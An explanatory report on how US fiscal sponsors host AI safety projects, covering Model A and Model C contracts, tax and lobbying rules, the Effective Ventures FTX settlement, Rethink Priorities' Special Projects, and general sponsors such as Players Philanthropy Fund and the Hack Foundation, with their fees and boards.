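# Fiscal sponsors that host AI safety projects, and the people who run them

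## What a fiscal sponsor does and what it controls

A fiscal sponsor is a tax-exempt charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. In the United States the sponsor is normally a public charity, meaning one with broad public support, that is exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The hosted project (sponsors also say "sponsee" or "sponsored project") keeps its own name, website and leader. Many AI safety projects work this way. A research group or training programme can have a dozen staff and raise a million dollars without being a legal entity.

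Projects use fiscal sponsors mainly because many funders give only to public charities. American donors can deduct gifts to a recognised charity from their taxable income, and foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants) can give to public charities with the least paperwork. A new group could found its own charity, but it would first have to incorporate, apply for exemption, recruit a board, and set up accounts and payroll. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Guidelines for Comprehensive Fiscal Sponsorship* point out that a sponsored project can raise charitable money as soon as the sponsor accepts it. In return, the project gives up some independence and pays a fee, typically 5 to 15 per cent of revenue according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). The case for a sponsor is weakest for very small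 American groups, because those expecting about $50,000 a year or less can apply for exemption on a short form and avoid the sponsor's fee.

### One grant, from funder to tax return

Suppose a funder awards $100,000 to a project that is legally part of its sponsor, and the sponsor charges 10 per cent. Social Impact Commons, a membership body for sponsors, describes what happens next in its model contract, the *'Model A' Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Template* (2023).

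The project's director finds the funder and prepares the proposal, but the sponsor signs the grant agreement because the project has no legal capacity to do so. The funder pays the sponsor. On the day the money arrives, the sponsor moves $10,000 into its own general fund and credits $90,000 to a restricted fund, usually a line in its accounts rather than a separate bank account. The sponsor may spend that $90,000 only on the project, but it normally keeps the interest on the balance.

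The director then spends against an annual budget agreed with the sponsor. If the director wants to hire a researcher, the sponsor becomes the employer. It runs the payroll, administers the benefits, and charges the salary, payroll taxes and benefits to the restricted fund. For office leases and contractors, too, the director approves the spending and the sponsor signs and pays. The sponsor sends the project regular financial reports. It also includes the grant and the spending in its own Form 990, the yearly public return in which a US charity reports its finances, directors, officers and their pay, so the project doesn't file one.

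### Model A and Model C

The arrangement just described is Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship. The letter comes from the lawyer Gregory Colvin's handbook, *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways To Do It Right*. Its summary, *The Models*, orders the options by how much financial independence the project keeps. The other common option is Model C, the pre-approved grant relationship, in which the project is a separate legal entity or person. A $100,000 gift raised for the project still goes to the sponsor first, but the sponsor then deducts its fee and grants the rest to the project, often in instalments. The project hires its own staff, pays its own bills, reports on its spending and returns any unused money.

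The terms below come from the Model A template and its companion, Social Impact Commons' *'Model C' Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Template* (2022). The fee ranges come from Northeastern University School of Law. Real contracts differ from both templates.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the money | The sponsor, which must use it for the project | The sponsor, until it makes the grant |
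| Who owns intellectual property | The sponsor, including the project's name and logo | The project, which must keep using it for the charitable purpose |
| Who employs the staff | The sponsor | The project |
| Who can be sued over the work | The sponsor | Generally the project |
| Who can end the arrangement | Either side, on 60 days' notice | Either side, on 30 days' notice; the sponsor at once if the project endangers its tax status |
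| Where leftover money goes | To a successor charity along with the project | To similar work of the sponsor's choosing, after it has asked the project's advice |
| Typical fee | 10–15% | 4–9% |

A Model C project has more freedom than a Model A project in how it uses money it has received. But as the row on leftover money shows, the template gives it a weaker claim to money still in the sponsor's account than a departing Model A project has.

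A Model A project's assets could also suffer if its sponsor gets into financial difficulty, according to Northeastern's guide. To limit this risk, the template has both parties record their intention that creditors with claims unrelated to the project cannot reach the restricted fund. This is useful, but the agreement does not by itself bind a creditor who didn't sign it.

### Why the sponsor cannot simply pass the money on

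The sponsor's control over the money is a condition of the tax treatment, so the sponsor and the project cannot agree to waive it. A 1968 US tax ruling, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489*, allows a charity to fund organisations that are not tax-exempt if it limits the money to projects that further its own charitable purposes, retains "control and discretion" over its use and keeps records to prove it. The law firm Adler & Colvin concluded from this in *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012) that a sponsor does more than administrative work, because it runs the project as its own under Model A and makes grants for its own purposes under Model C.

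Adler & Colvin's *Model C Fiscal Sponsorship the More Formal the Better* (2012) explains that if a sponsor acts as a mere conduit, donors could lose their deductions and foundations could discover that they had not paid a proper public charity. The sponsor has more to lose, because the IRS can revoke its tax exemption. In *Determination Letter 201712014* (2017), the IRS did this to a charity that sponsored numerous projects, after finding that the charity often lacked discretion and control over the funds and could not document that they went to charitable ends. A sponsor that never asks for receipts or rejects an expense may be easier to work with, but it puts every project it hosts at risk.

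Lobbying by a Model A project also counts as the sponsor's own and uses up the sponsor's lobbying allowance, according to Alliance for Justice's *Fiscal Sponsors and Advocacy* (2025). A charity that opts for the expenditure test, usually the more generous of two tests, may spend on lobbying 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of everything above $1.5 million. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives a ceiling of $1 million. Only a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators, and a charity that overspends owes a 25 per cent tax on the excess, according to Political Law Briefing (2026).

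The $1 million ceiling on lobbying mainly affects large sponsors, because a charity reaches it at $17 million of annual spending. Twenty independent charities spending $1 million each could each spend $175,000 on lobbying, or $3.5 million together. As projects of a single Model A sponsor, they would share a limit of $1 million. The amount an AI policy project can spend on backing or opposing bills therefore depends partly on its sponsor's other projects. Both Social Impact Commons templates require projects to submit lobbying plans to the sponsor for approval in advance.

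The IRS, in *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, describes an absolute ban on supporting or opposing candidates, and organizations that violate it can lose their tax exemption. Because a Model A project is legally part of the sponsor, an endorsement of a candidate on the project's website counts as the sponsor's endorsement.

### Project leader, sponsor's board, advisory board

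Under the Social Impact Commons template for Model A projects, the project director runs fundraising, strategy, branding and staffing from day to day, and the sponsor may not enter a contract for the project without the director's consent. But the director is an employee or volunteer of the sponsor, and a contract that the director signs alone is void. Every hiring, dismissal and disciplinary decision needs the sponsor's approval.

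The sponsor's board of directors has final authority, and the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors calls it the "ultimate governing body" of all the projects. Under the template, the board and the sponsor's executive director should leave programme decisions alone unless they threaten the tax exemption, break written policy or create undue legal, regulatory or reputational risk, and should talk to the project before stepping in. How much this protects a project depends on how the sponsor interprets "reputational", since a cautious board could apply the word to a provocative report or a public campaign against an AI company. But directors who "lend" a project the charity's tax number and let it run itself abdicate their duties, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Article on Fiscal Sponsor Legal Obligations*.

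Many projects also have an advisory board or steering committee. In the template, this body sets strategy with the director, oversees the director's work and decides whether the project should leave the sponsor. It cannot sign contracts or stop the sponsor from removing the director, since the sponsor only has to seek its advice. Its members generally do not owe the project fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty that the sponsor's directors have. A list of advisers on a project's website therefore doesn't show who governs the project.

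An advisory group has some power over the sponsor if it is a party to the contract. Social Impact Commons recommends this arrangement, with the group forming an unincorporated association whose sole legal purpose is to hold and enforce the sponsor's promises. If the project director is the only signatory for the project, the person with the right to enforce the contract is on the sponsor's payroll.

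Those promises matter most in the exit clause, which sets how much notice each side gives, where the money, name, data and copyrights go, and who decides whether the charity taking over the project is suitable. Under the template, the committee proposes another 501(c)(3) charity, and the sponsor decides in good faith whether that charity has the capacity to take on the project. If it does not, the two sides can postpone the move. A project that shows no activity for twelve months can lose this protection, and the sponsor may then use the remaining assets for any purpose that charity law permits. Fees cause disagreement at exit because a sponsor that took its percentage when the money arrived has already charged for administering funds it now hands over. Social Impact Commons suggests refunding the fee on the transferred balance and billing for the transition.

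### Effective Ventures and shared liability

Effective Ventures is the best-documented case of one sponsor's problems affecting all its projects. The name covers two separate legal entities, a British charity and an American one, as 80,000 Hours explained in *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*. Together they hosted much of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good and has supplied AI safety with many of its staff and donors. Their projects included the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the pledge organisation Giving What We Can and, for a time, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

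Both charities had taken money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its foundation. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Eight days later the British charity reported a serious incident to its regulator, the Charity Commission, according to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. One of its trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December.

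In its report of 22 May 2024, the Commission cleared the trustees of failing in their duties. They had ring-fenced the money quickly, and the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX funds. The two connected trustees resigned during the inquiry. The Commission was less satisfied with how the charity was run before the collapse. Until October 2022, the charity did not require incoming trustees to disclose potential conflicts. It had financial policies but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the outcome as a finding of no wrongdoing. That description fits the trustees' response to the crisis better than the controls they had inherited or built.

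The British charity returned $4,246,503 to the FTX estate. Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* puts the two charities' combined payment at $26,786,503, equal to everything they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, so the American charity's share was about $22.5 million. According to the group, all of this was either FTX money or money whose original donors knew of and supported its use for the settlement, which would mean that no donor to a hosted project such as 80,000 Hours unknowingly paid for it. But for about a year, every hosted project had to raise funds while Effective Ventures faced a claim of that size. The law firm Mintz, which Effective Ventures hired to investigate, found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. The group published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege.

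In the same statement, from December 2023, Effective Ventures announced that it would move its projects into their own legal entities over one to two years. It argued that the events had exposed the drawbacks of centralisation and that separate organisations would be more resilient. Giving What We Can completed its move on 31 August 2024. 80,000 Hours took until spring 2025, well over a year after the announcement and much longer than a 60-day notice period. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that it had become two British entities with separate boards: a nonprofit company that runs the website, podcast and advice service, and a registered charity that handles donations and owns the intellectual property.

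### Finding out who hosts whom

The US has no register of fiscal sponsorships. Ripon Advance's *Smucker-led Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act heads to full House* (2026) reported that charities have no uniform duty to disclose them. A bill to create such a duty, H.R. 9721, passed the House Ways and Means Committee by 23 votes to 15 on 22 July 2026.

Finding out who sponsors a project and who runs the sponsor requires several kinds of record. Sponsors often list their projects, but these lists can be out of date. A project's donation page is often more useful, because the donor's receipt has to come from the sponsor and, under the National Network's guidelines, projects should disclose the affiliation in writing wherever they solicit money. The sponsor's Form 990 shows its officers, their pay and the sponsor's size. The form reveals little about Model A projects, because their income and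 spending are combined with the sponsor's own, but Model C re-grants to organisations may appear among the grants it lists.

The most useful single record of fiscal sponsorship in AI safety is the list of grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors. Each row gives the organisation, the amount, the purpose and the "receiving charity", the legal entity to be paid. When the receiving charity is not the organisation itself, it is often a fiscal sponsor. In the 2026 round, the receiving charity was Ashgro for AI Safety Camp, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for the ILINA Program, and Rethink Priorities for the Centre for AI Security and Access. Comparing rounds shows when an organisation's receiving charity has changed. The Centre for Effective Altruism's was Effective Ventures Foundation USA in 2025 and its own corporation in 2026.

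Not every payee in the column is a fiscal sponsor. Some are universities receiving money for their own laboratories, and some are companies, such as Apollo Research PBC, despite the column's heading. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience appears with Founders Pledge, which could be its sponsor or could simply have passed on the payment. The list also covers only one group of funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, backed the 2025 grants, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him for many of those in 2026. Projects they do not fund are not listed. Each row records a recommendation, not a completed payment, and does not include the contract terms. "General support of" a project can describe a Model A programme, a Model C re-grant or a single grant passed along as a favour, and only the agreement or a statement from one of the parties can settle which.

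## Rethink Priorities Special Projects

Rethink Priorities is a research charity that also acts as a fiscal sponsor. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in California in 2018 to compare ways of doing good, in fields from fish welfare to AI policy. It grew from one and a half full-time posts to nearly fifty in four years. In 2022 it began offering the administrative skills behind that growth to other projects, through a programme called Special Projects. Carolyn Footitt ran the programme as acting director with two associates, María de la Lama and Cristina Schmidt Ibáñez.

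When it announced the programme, Rethink Priorities distinguished between incubated and external projects. Its own staff start incubated projects, which later close or become independent organisations. People outside Rethink Priorities lead external projects, pay a fee for support and keep "autonomy and decision-making authority". The first incubated projects included LAISR, a retreat on AI strategy, and Condor Camp, a training programme for Brazilian students. The only external project at the time was Epoch, a new group studying trends in AI.

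### Services and control

For an external project, Rethink Priorities receives grants, keeps the accounts, handles tax and legal compliance, signs contracts and pays bills. It can employ the project's staff through its American charity or its British company. In other countries it uses an employer of record, a firm that acts as the legal employer where an organisation has no entity of its own. Rethink Priorities set up the British company in 2023 to employ people living in the UK, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025).

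The programme also offers help with work visas, recruitment, events, management training and website copy, according to its web page, *Special Projects*. In its late-2024 call for applicants, *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, Rethink Priorities warned that it could not guarantee a visa. It would coordinate and review grant applications, but not write them or speak to funders on a project's behalf.

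The arrangement looks like Model A because Rethink Priorities employs the staff and extends its own tax exemption to the project. The promised autonomy is therefore subject to the authority of the sponsor's board. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that Rethink Priorities started, states in its *Governance*, as of April 2026, that "we are accountable to Rethink Priorities' Board of Directors".

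### Who runs it

Davis and Wildeford led Rethink Priorities jointly until it announced that Davis would be sole CEO and Wildeford would concentrate on AI. Davis's first full year as sole CEO was 2025, and Footitt became permanent chief operating officer (COO) that year.

Both still held those posts in April 2026, the date of Rethink Priorities' newest team page. Special Projects then had five staff, none with the title of programme director. Matthew Fargo was senior manager, Lara La Barbera and Kevin Neilon were managers, and Amy Jehan and Sydney Logozzo were associates.

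The board's officers were Nikolai Vetr (president), Tim Shavers (secretary) and Asheem Singh (treasurer). The other board members were Kirsty Henderson, Abi Olvera, Konstantin Sietzy and Daniel Stein, and the page listed Davis alongside them. The board had final legal authority over the hosted projects, and none of the project leaders in the table below was a member.

### Volume of work and the fee

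By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest in fiscal sponsorship and supported 15 projects. These figures are only a rough guide to an applicant's chances, because the 15 may include projects that its own staff started. The projects had spent $19.7 million in direct costs. The team had brought 114 project employees on board, 42 of whom it had recruited itself, and had obtained 32 US and UK visas.

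Most of the programme's project spending is recent. It forecast $6.45 million for 2024. For 2025, *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, Greig and colleagues, 2025) reported eight sponsored projects, one further client on a service contract and forecast project spending of $7,695,887. Supporting them cost $650,000, about 8.4 per cent of project spending.

New projects typically pay 14 per cent or more, depending on their size and needs. This is towards the top of the 10 to 15 per cent range that Northeastern gives for Model A. It would be a mistake, though, to subtract 8.4 from 14 and call the difference a profit margin, for several reasons:

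- **The percentages may have different bases.** Sponsors often charge a share of the money coming in, while the 8.4 per cent is a share of project spending. A 14 per cent fee on $100,000 leaves $86,000 to spend, so the fee equals 16.3 per cent of spending. If the $650,000 came on top of project spending, it was 7.8 per cent of the combined total.
- **The $650,000 is probably incomplete.** It works out at $162,500 for each of the team's four full-time posts, which doesn't leave much for shared finance, legal and management costs. Davis and colleagues also note that the charity's separate core operations budget includes some extra support for Special Projects.
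- **The 14 per cent is a starting rate for newcomers.** Existing projects may pay less or more, and Rethink Priorities does not report the programme's total fee income alongside these figures.

Rethink Priorities describes the programme as self-sustaining from fees. The published numbers are compatible with that but can't confirm it.

### The AI-related projects

The table lists projects that work wholly or partly on AI. "Hosted" means that Davis and colleagues still described the project as sponsored in November 2025. The date after each leader's name is the date of the source for that name.

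| Project | Work | Leader | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, now Epoch AI | Data and research on AI trends | Jaime Sevilla (April 2026) | Left |
| Apollo Research | Tests of AI models for deception and scheming | Marius Hobbhahn (November 2026) | Left |
| IAPS | AI policy research and fellowships | Jenny Marron (2025) | Exit planned for summer 2026; completion unconfirmed |
| Truthful AI | Research on deception and misalignment in language models | Owain Evans (November 2025) | Hosted |
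| Centre for AI Security and Access | Wider global access to AI, with safeguards | Sumaya Nur and Joanna Wiaterek (November 2025) | Hosted; still paid through Rethink Priorities in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round |
| Vista Institute for AI Policy | Courses and workshops on AI law | Aishwarya Saxena, co-director (November 2025) | Hosted |
| Global Challenges Project | Student workshops on AI and biological risks | Wrena Sproat (end of 2025) | Hosted |
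| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | Forecasting research and AI tools for estimation | Not found | Hosted |
| Consultants for Impact | Career advice for consultants, with some placements in AI safety | Sarah Pomeranz (late 2024) | Hosted |

IAPS does not fit neatly into either of the 2022 categories because it began inside Rethink Priorities but has described itself as a fiscally sponsored project. The charity's own counts are also unclear. Davis and colleagues mention nine "fiscal sponsees" in one place and eight plus a service contract in another. Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* includes IAPS among nine initiatives that Special Projects supported.

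In its 2024 call for applicants, Rethink Priorities argued that new organisations benefit most from ready-made infrastructure and lose the least by following a sponsor's rules. This implies that sponsorship becomes less attractive as a project grows, which broadly matches the histories of Epoch, Apollo and IAPS.

### Epoch becomes its own nonprofit

Epoch started in April 2022 with a $1.96 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In its first impact report, Epoch said it had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time posts, and called the Special Projects team "a core part of our success".

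It is unclear when Epoch left Rethink Priorities, which still listed it among the projects it had supported in 2024. Davis and colleagues did not include Epoch among the projects they profiled in November 2025. Rethink Priorities' 2024 accounts record $3.5 million of grants to other nonprofits, after none in 2023, with $3.1 million still owed at the end of the year. These grants could be the transfer of a departing project's balance, but the expense line does not identify the recipients.

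Rethink Priorities now labels Epoch "previously sponsored" without giving a reason. Epoch has since outgrown the arrangement. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026, which is more than Rethink Priorities spent in all of 2024. At 14 per cent, the fee on that grant would have been about $3.2 million, though a project of that size would presumably have negotiated a lower rate.

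Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* listed 23 staff in April 2026, four of them in operations, finance or personnel. Epoch's board consisted of Sevilla, de la Lama and the AI researchers Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. De la Lama, one of the two original Special Projects associates, is now Epoch's COO, according to Epoch AI's *María de la Lama*. Half the board therefore also manages Epoch. Epoch gained directors who know its work well, but lost the independence from management that an outside sponsor's board had provided.

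### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo Research (2026) went further, announcing on 20 January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. It argued that demand for its safety tests was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. It also wanted to sell software for monitoring AI agents, and raised its first investment round, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build that software. Apollo had discussed a possible change of this kind since its launch in 2023 and reports that it was open about this with the foundations that funded it.

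A charity cannot simply give valuable property to a company with private investors. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property that the new company needed, and the company bought it from "the non-profit entity" at that value. The announcement doesn't give the price or identify the valuer or the nonprofit. Under a standard Model A contract, the seller would have been Rethink Priorities, but Apollo also wrote that the nonprofit entity's future was undecided, which suggests that a separate body may have existed. Any leftover money is to go to work that fits the nonprofit's mission, such as building the field of AI evaluations.

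The new company began with a board of three. Apollo reserved one seat for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also advises Epoch, was the first to hold it. The board will get a second mission seat if it grows to six. The arrangement guarantees that someone on the board can put the mission first, but the other two directors can outvote that person, and the announcement does not mention a veto. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

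By November 2026, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* described the conversion as complete. Hobbhahn was still CEO, with Chris Akin as COO, Charlotte Stix as chief governance officer and Alexander Meinke as head of research.

### IAPS prepares to leave

IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities' own AI governance team, so its exit meant separating staff as well as accounts. Wildeford co-founded both organisations. Renan Araujo, who had worked on Condor Camp, was promoted to director of programmes at IAPS. The institute's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director* announced his promotion along with Marron's, and Wildeford's move to chief strategy officer. Marron had previously worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department.

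A reader of the November 2025 report asked why the IAPS team had left and why Rethink Priorities now wanted to start another AI strategy team. Davis replied that both organisations thought they could have more impact separately, partly because they needed different operational support. IAPS concentrated on policy in Washington, and Davis saw room for Rethink Priorities to explore new research areas and incubate new groups.

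The institute's size makes the difference in needs easy to believe. In January 2026, IAPS's *Finance Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, projected an annual budget of about $10 million and some 50 staff by the end of the year. That would make IAPS larger than the research operation of its host, Rethink Priorities, whose core budget for 2026, excluding both IAPS and Special Projects, was $7.5 million.

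Davis and colleagues reported that IAPS's coming spin-out, together with changing American compliance rules, had placed extra demands on Rethink Priorities' operations. IAPS needed new American and British entities to hire staff and sponsor visas in both countries. It was recruiting its first dedicated finance employee to set up the accounts, with help from Rethink Priorities' finance team.

The advertisement gave summer 2026 as the date of the spin-out. The IAPS web page for O'Brien's *After Mythos* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, still had the sponsorship notice at the bottom. The notice was absent from IAPS's advertisement for a *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate*, which had a September deadline. This suggests that the separation went ahead, but the second advertisement does not confirm it or name a new board. No information was found on who now governs IAPS.

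### Truthful AI and the testimonials

Truthful AI moved the other way, from another fiscal sponsor to Rethink Priorities. Evans, its director, does not name the previous sponsor or explain the move in the statement that Davis and colleagues published. Evans writes that without Rethink Priorities the group would have lost considerable time setting itself up or finding another sponsor, "if that had been possible at all". Rethink Priorities also allowed Evans to keep a work visa. When a sponsor is the legal employer, changing sponsors can put the project leader's right to work in the country at risk, which makes a bad sponsor harder to leave than the contract's notice period suggests.

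Rethink Priorities selected this statement and the others it publishes, all of which are favourable. They are most useful where they describe a specific service. Saxena, for example, credits the team with hiring Vista's director of programme strategy, and Nur and Wiaterek report that it enabled their new centre to receive tax-exempt grants quickly. Larger claims deserve more caution. Pomeranz attributed nearly 90 per cent of Consultants for Impact's results over a year to the full-time leader and bigger team that sponsorship had made possible, but gave no method for the estimate. Epoch put a former Special Projects associate in charge of its operations, which is better evidence of the team's quality because Epoch had its own money and work at stake.

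## Players Philanthropy Fund, SEE and the Hack Foundation: sponsors for charities of every kind

Rethink Priorities sponsors a small number of projects close to its own research. Other AI safety projects share a sponsor with athletes' foundations, climate campaigns and high-school robotics teams. Three general sponsors appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list: Players Philanthropy Fund (PPF), Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE) and the Hack Foundation. PPF charges 6 per cent, SEE 6.5 per cent and the Hack Foundation 7 per cent. Rethink Priorities starts at 14 per cent, so a new project with a $500,000 grant would keep $470,000 at PPF and about $430,000 at Rethink Priorities. For their lower fees, the general sponsors mostly provide accounting, payments and tax paperwork, without the recruitment and visa work that Rethink Priorities' team does.

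### Players Philanthropy Fund

Matt Stover, a former Baltimore Ravens kicker, and Seth McDonnell, who worked in philanthropy, met in 2010 and set up Players Philanthropy Fund (PPF) to help athletes run charities without breaking tax rules. According to *About PPF*, they began by managing donor-advised funds. These didn't suit athletes who wanted to run programmes or hold events, so PPF turned to fiscal sponsorship. It now counts more than 650 projects, with work in all 50 US states and 35 countries.

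PPF takes its 6 per cent from each month's deposits, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund*. It offers both Model A and Model C, and asks applicants to have a yearly budget of at least $30,000. Each project has its own bank account, which its leaders can view at any time but cannot operate. This makes the project's money easier to trace than if it were only a line in the sponsor's books.

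Stover and McDonnell are both vice presidents and directors. Alan Helfer is treasurer, Jenna Webster is corporate secretary, and the other directors are Joe Foss, Paul Foreman, Nik Kapauan and Maura Jackson. These names come from PPF's undated board list, which has no president or chief executive. The directors' backgrounds are in sport, business and philanthropy, and include Foreman's role as president of a paving company.

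### Tarbell and the borrowed name

The Tarbell Fellowship, which trains and funds journalists who cover AI, operated as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA Training for Good". An American organisation can use a DBA ("doing business as") to trade under a name other than its legal one, as the Hack Foundation does when it calls itself Hack Club. The trade name does not create a new legal entity, so Players Philanthropy Fund was the party that a funder paid or a claimant would have had to sue.

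This points to Model A, because a Model C project has its own legal identity and would not need to use PPF's. Someone checking a grant to Training for Good would therefore have found the tax return under PPF's name, which is associated with American football. This isn't improper, but a project's public name can reveal little about who is responsible for it.

Tarbell has since left PPF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $520,000 for it through PPF in 2024. In 2025 the fund recommended $583,000 for Tarbell's own corporation, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Inc., and a matching pledge of up to $200,000 that depended on Tarbell raising money elsewhere. In 2026 it recommended $807,000 for the same corporation.

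The table lists the AI projects for which PPF was the receiving charity from 2024 to 2026. A dash means only that the fund recommended nothing for the project that year.

| Project | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Fellowship | $520,000 | Paid directly | Paid directly |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $184,000 | $228,000, plus up to $100,000 in matching | $48,000 |
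| AGI Inherent Non-Safety | $135,000 | – | – |
| Psychosecurity Ethics @ EURAIO | $38,000 | – | – |
| EthicsNet Creed.Space | – | $80,000 | – |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | – | $20,000, plus up to $63,000 in matching | Paid directly |

Excluding the matching pledges, recommendations through PPF fell from $877,000 in 2024 to $328,000 in 2025 and $48,000 in 2026. Much of the drop came from projects leaving PPF. Compassion in Machine Learning, since renamed Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, became its own receiving charity in 2026, when its recommendation rose to $457,000. As with Epoch and IAPS, its funding grew around the time it became independent, but the list doesn't show which led to the other.

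Before these grants, PPF had received AI safety funding of $582,000 for the Language Model Safety Fund in 2022 and $683,000 for Arkose in 2023.

### Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs

SEE, a California charity, has sponsored projects since 1994. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs* says SEE charges 6.5 per cent on every donation, and Grantable's *SEE Fiscal Sponsorship Program* gives the same figure for SEE's "cost share". Neither is SEE's own document, and the directory entry may be old. It lists 70 projects and names Trevis Bird as managing director, whereas Candid's *Jennifer Hoffman* identifies Hoffman as chief executive.

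Hoffman joined in 2003, when SEE had revenue of about $1 million. According to Candid's profile, she raised that to more than $100 million a year. Impala's *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE) Inc* lists slightly lower revenue for 2024, $94.6 million, and a budget of $71.6 million. By either revenue figure, SEE was more than four times the size of the Hack Foundation in 2024.

The University of Washington's *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs* describes SEE's projects as "not separate organizations" but extensions of SEE's own mission, which is effectively Model A sponsorship. The mission is also political. According to the directory entry, projects must promote progressive social or environmental change. An AI policy group that wants both American parties to listen to it might reasonably hesitate to become a legal part of SEE, even if SEE has little objection to what the group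 writes about AI.

SEE's link with AI safety is thin. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $424,000 for Global Shield, an advocacy group, and $53,000 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. SEE was the receiving charity for both. The institute had used SEE since at least 2019, and the grants recommended for it through SEE total $555,000. Both organisations work on catastrophic risks in general, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The grants were for general support, so it is impossible to tell from them how much paid for work on AI.

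Neither organisation appears in the 2025 or 2026 rounds. They may have left SEE, or the fund may not have recommended them, so their current sponsor is unconfirmed. No project devoted to AI safety appears under SEE in any round from 2019 to 2026.

One other project, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, moved from SEE to PPF. The alliance, which plans for food supply after a catastrophe, used SEE to receive donations in 2019, PPF in 2021 and its own organisation by late 2022. Projects like this one seem to treat a general sponsor as a service they can replace.

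### How a coding charity came to host AI policy

The Hack Foundation dates from 2016, when it became the legal entity behind Hack Club, a network of high-school programmers. The clubs needed somewhere to keep money, which is hard for teenagers to arrange. In 2018 the foundation became their fiscal sponsor through HCB, software that gives each group a balance, debit cards, a donation page and a place to upload receipts. Groups other than coding clubs can also use HCB, and a small-town newspaper in Vermont has done so.

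The Hack Foundation formally widened its sponsorship in 2023 to "a broader array of charitable and educational activities", according to its 2024 Form 990 as reproduced by Siviq. Climate funders helped pay for the expansion. Grantable's *The Hack Foundation* lists a $150,000 grant in 2024 from the 128 Collective Foundation for "development of fiscal sponsorship capacity", along with many grants for climate projects it hosted. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *The Hack Foundation* lists the foundation under Model A, with the note "No eligibility criteria. We're fairly open-ended".

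The AI Policy Institute and the Meaning Alignment Institute first appear with the Hack Foundation in the 2024 rounds, the year after the foundation widened its scope. Neither appears to have published its reasons for choosing the foundation, but the timing, the open admission policy and the 7 per cent fee make the choice unsurprising.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, which Joe Edelman co-founded, tries to align AI with human values. One of its methods, moral graph elicitation, gathers people's judgements about which values are wiser and uses them to train models, according to Hugging Face's *Meaning Alignment Institute*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $145,000 for the institute in 2024, $149,000 in 2025 and $157,000 in 2026, each time through the Hack Foundation.

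The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and briefs members of Congress, is much larger. The fund recommended $442,000 for it in 2024 and $1,635,000 in 2025. The institute confirmed in Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education* that it had received the 2025 sum as a $200,000 "speculation grant", a kind of advance, and a main grant of $1.435 million. At 7 per cent, the foundation's fee on the 2025 sum would have been about $114,000, equal to about 14 per cent of the $812,269 in fees it collected from all its projects in 2024.

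Daniel Colson founded the institute and is its executive director. Mark Beall is president, and Peter Wildeford, previously of IAPS, is head of policy. The institute planned a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026. It is unclear whether the Hack Foundation still hosts it. The institute calls itself a 501(c)(3) and names no sponsor on the fundraising page, and it has no entry in the 2026 round. Hosted projects often describe themselves by their sponsor's tax status, so the institute may have its own exemption or may still use the foundation's.

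### The Hack Foundation's board and its closed door

Zach Latta is the foundation's executive director and president, and Christina Asquith is chief operating officer. Both sit on the board with Tom Preston-Werner (secretary) and Quinn Slack (treasurer). In 2024, Asquith earned $219,305 and Latta $119,146, while the other two directors were unpaid, according to ProPublica's *Hack Foundation*. Melanie Smith signed a December 2025 letter as director of operations for fiscal sponsorship.

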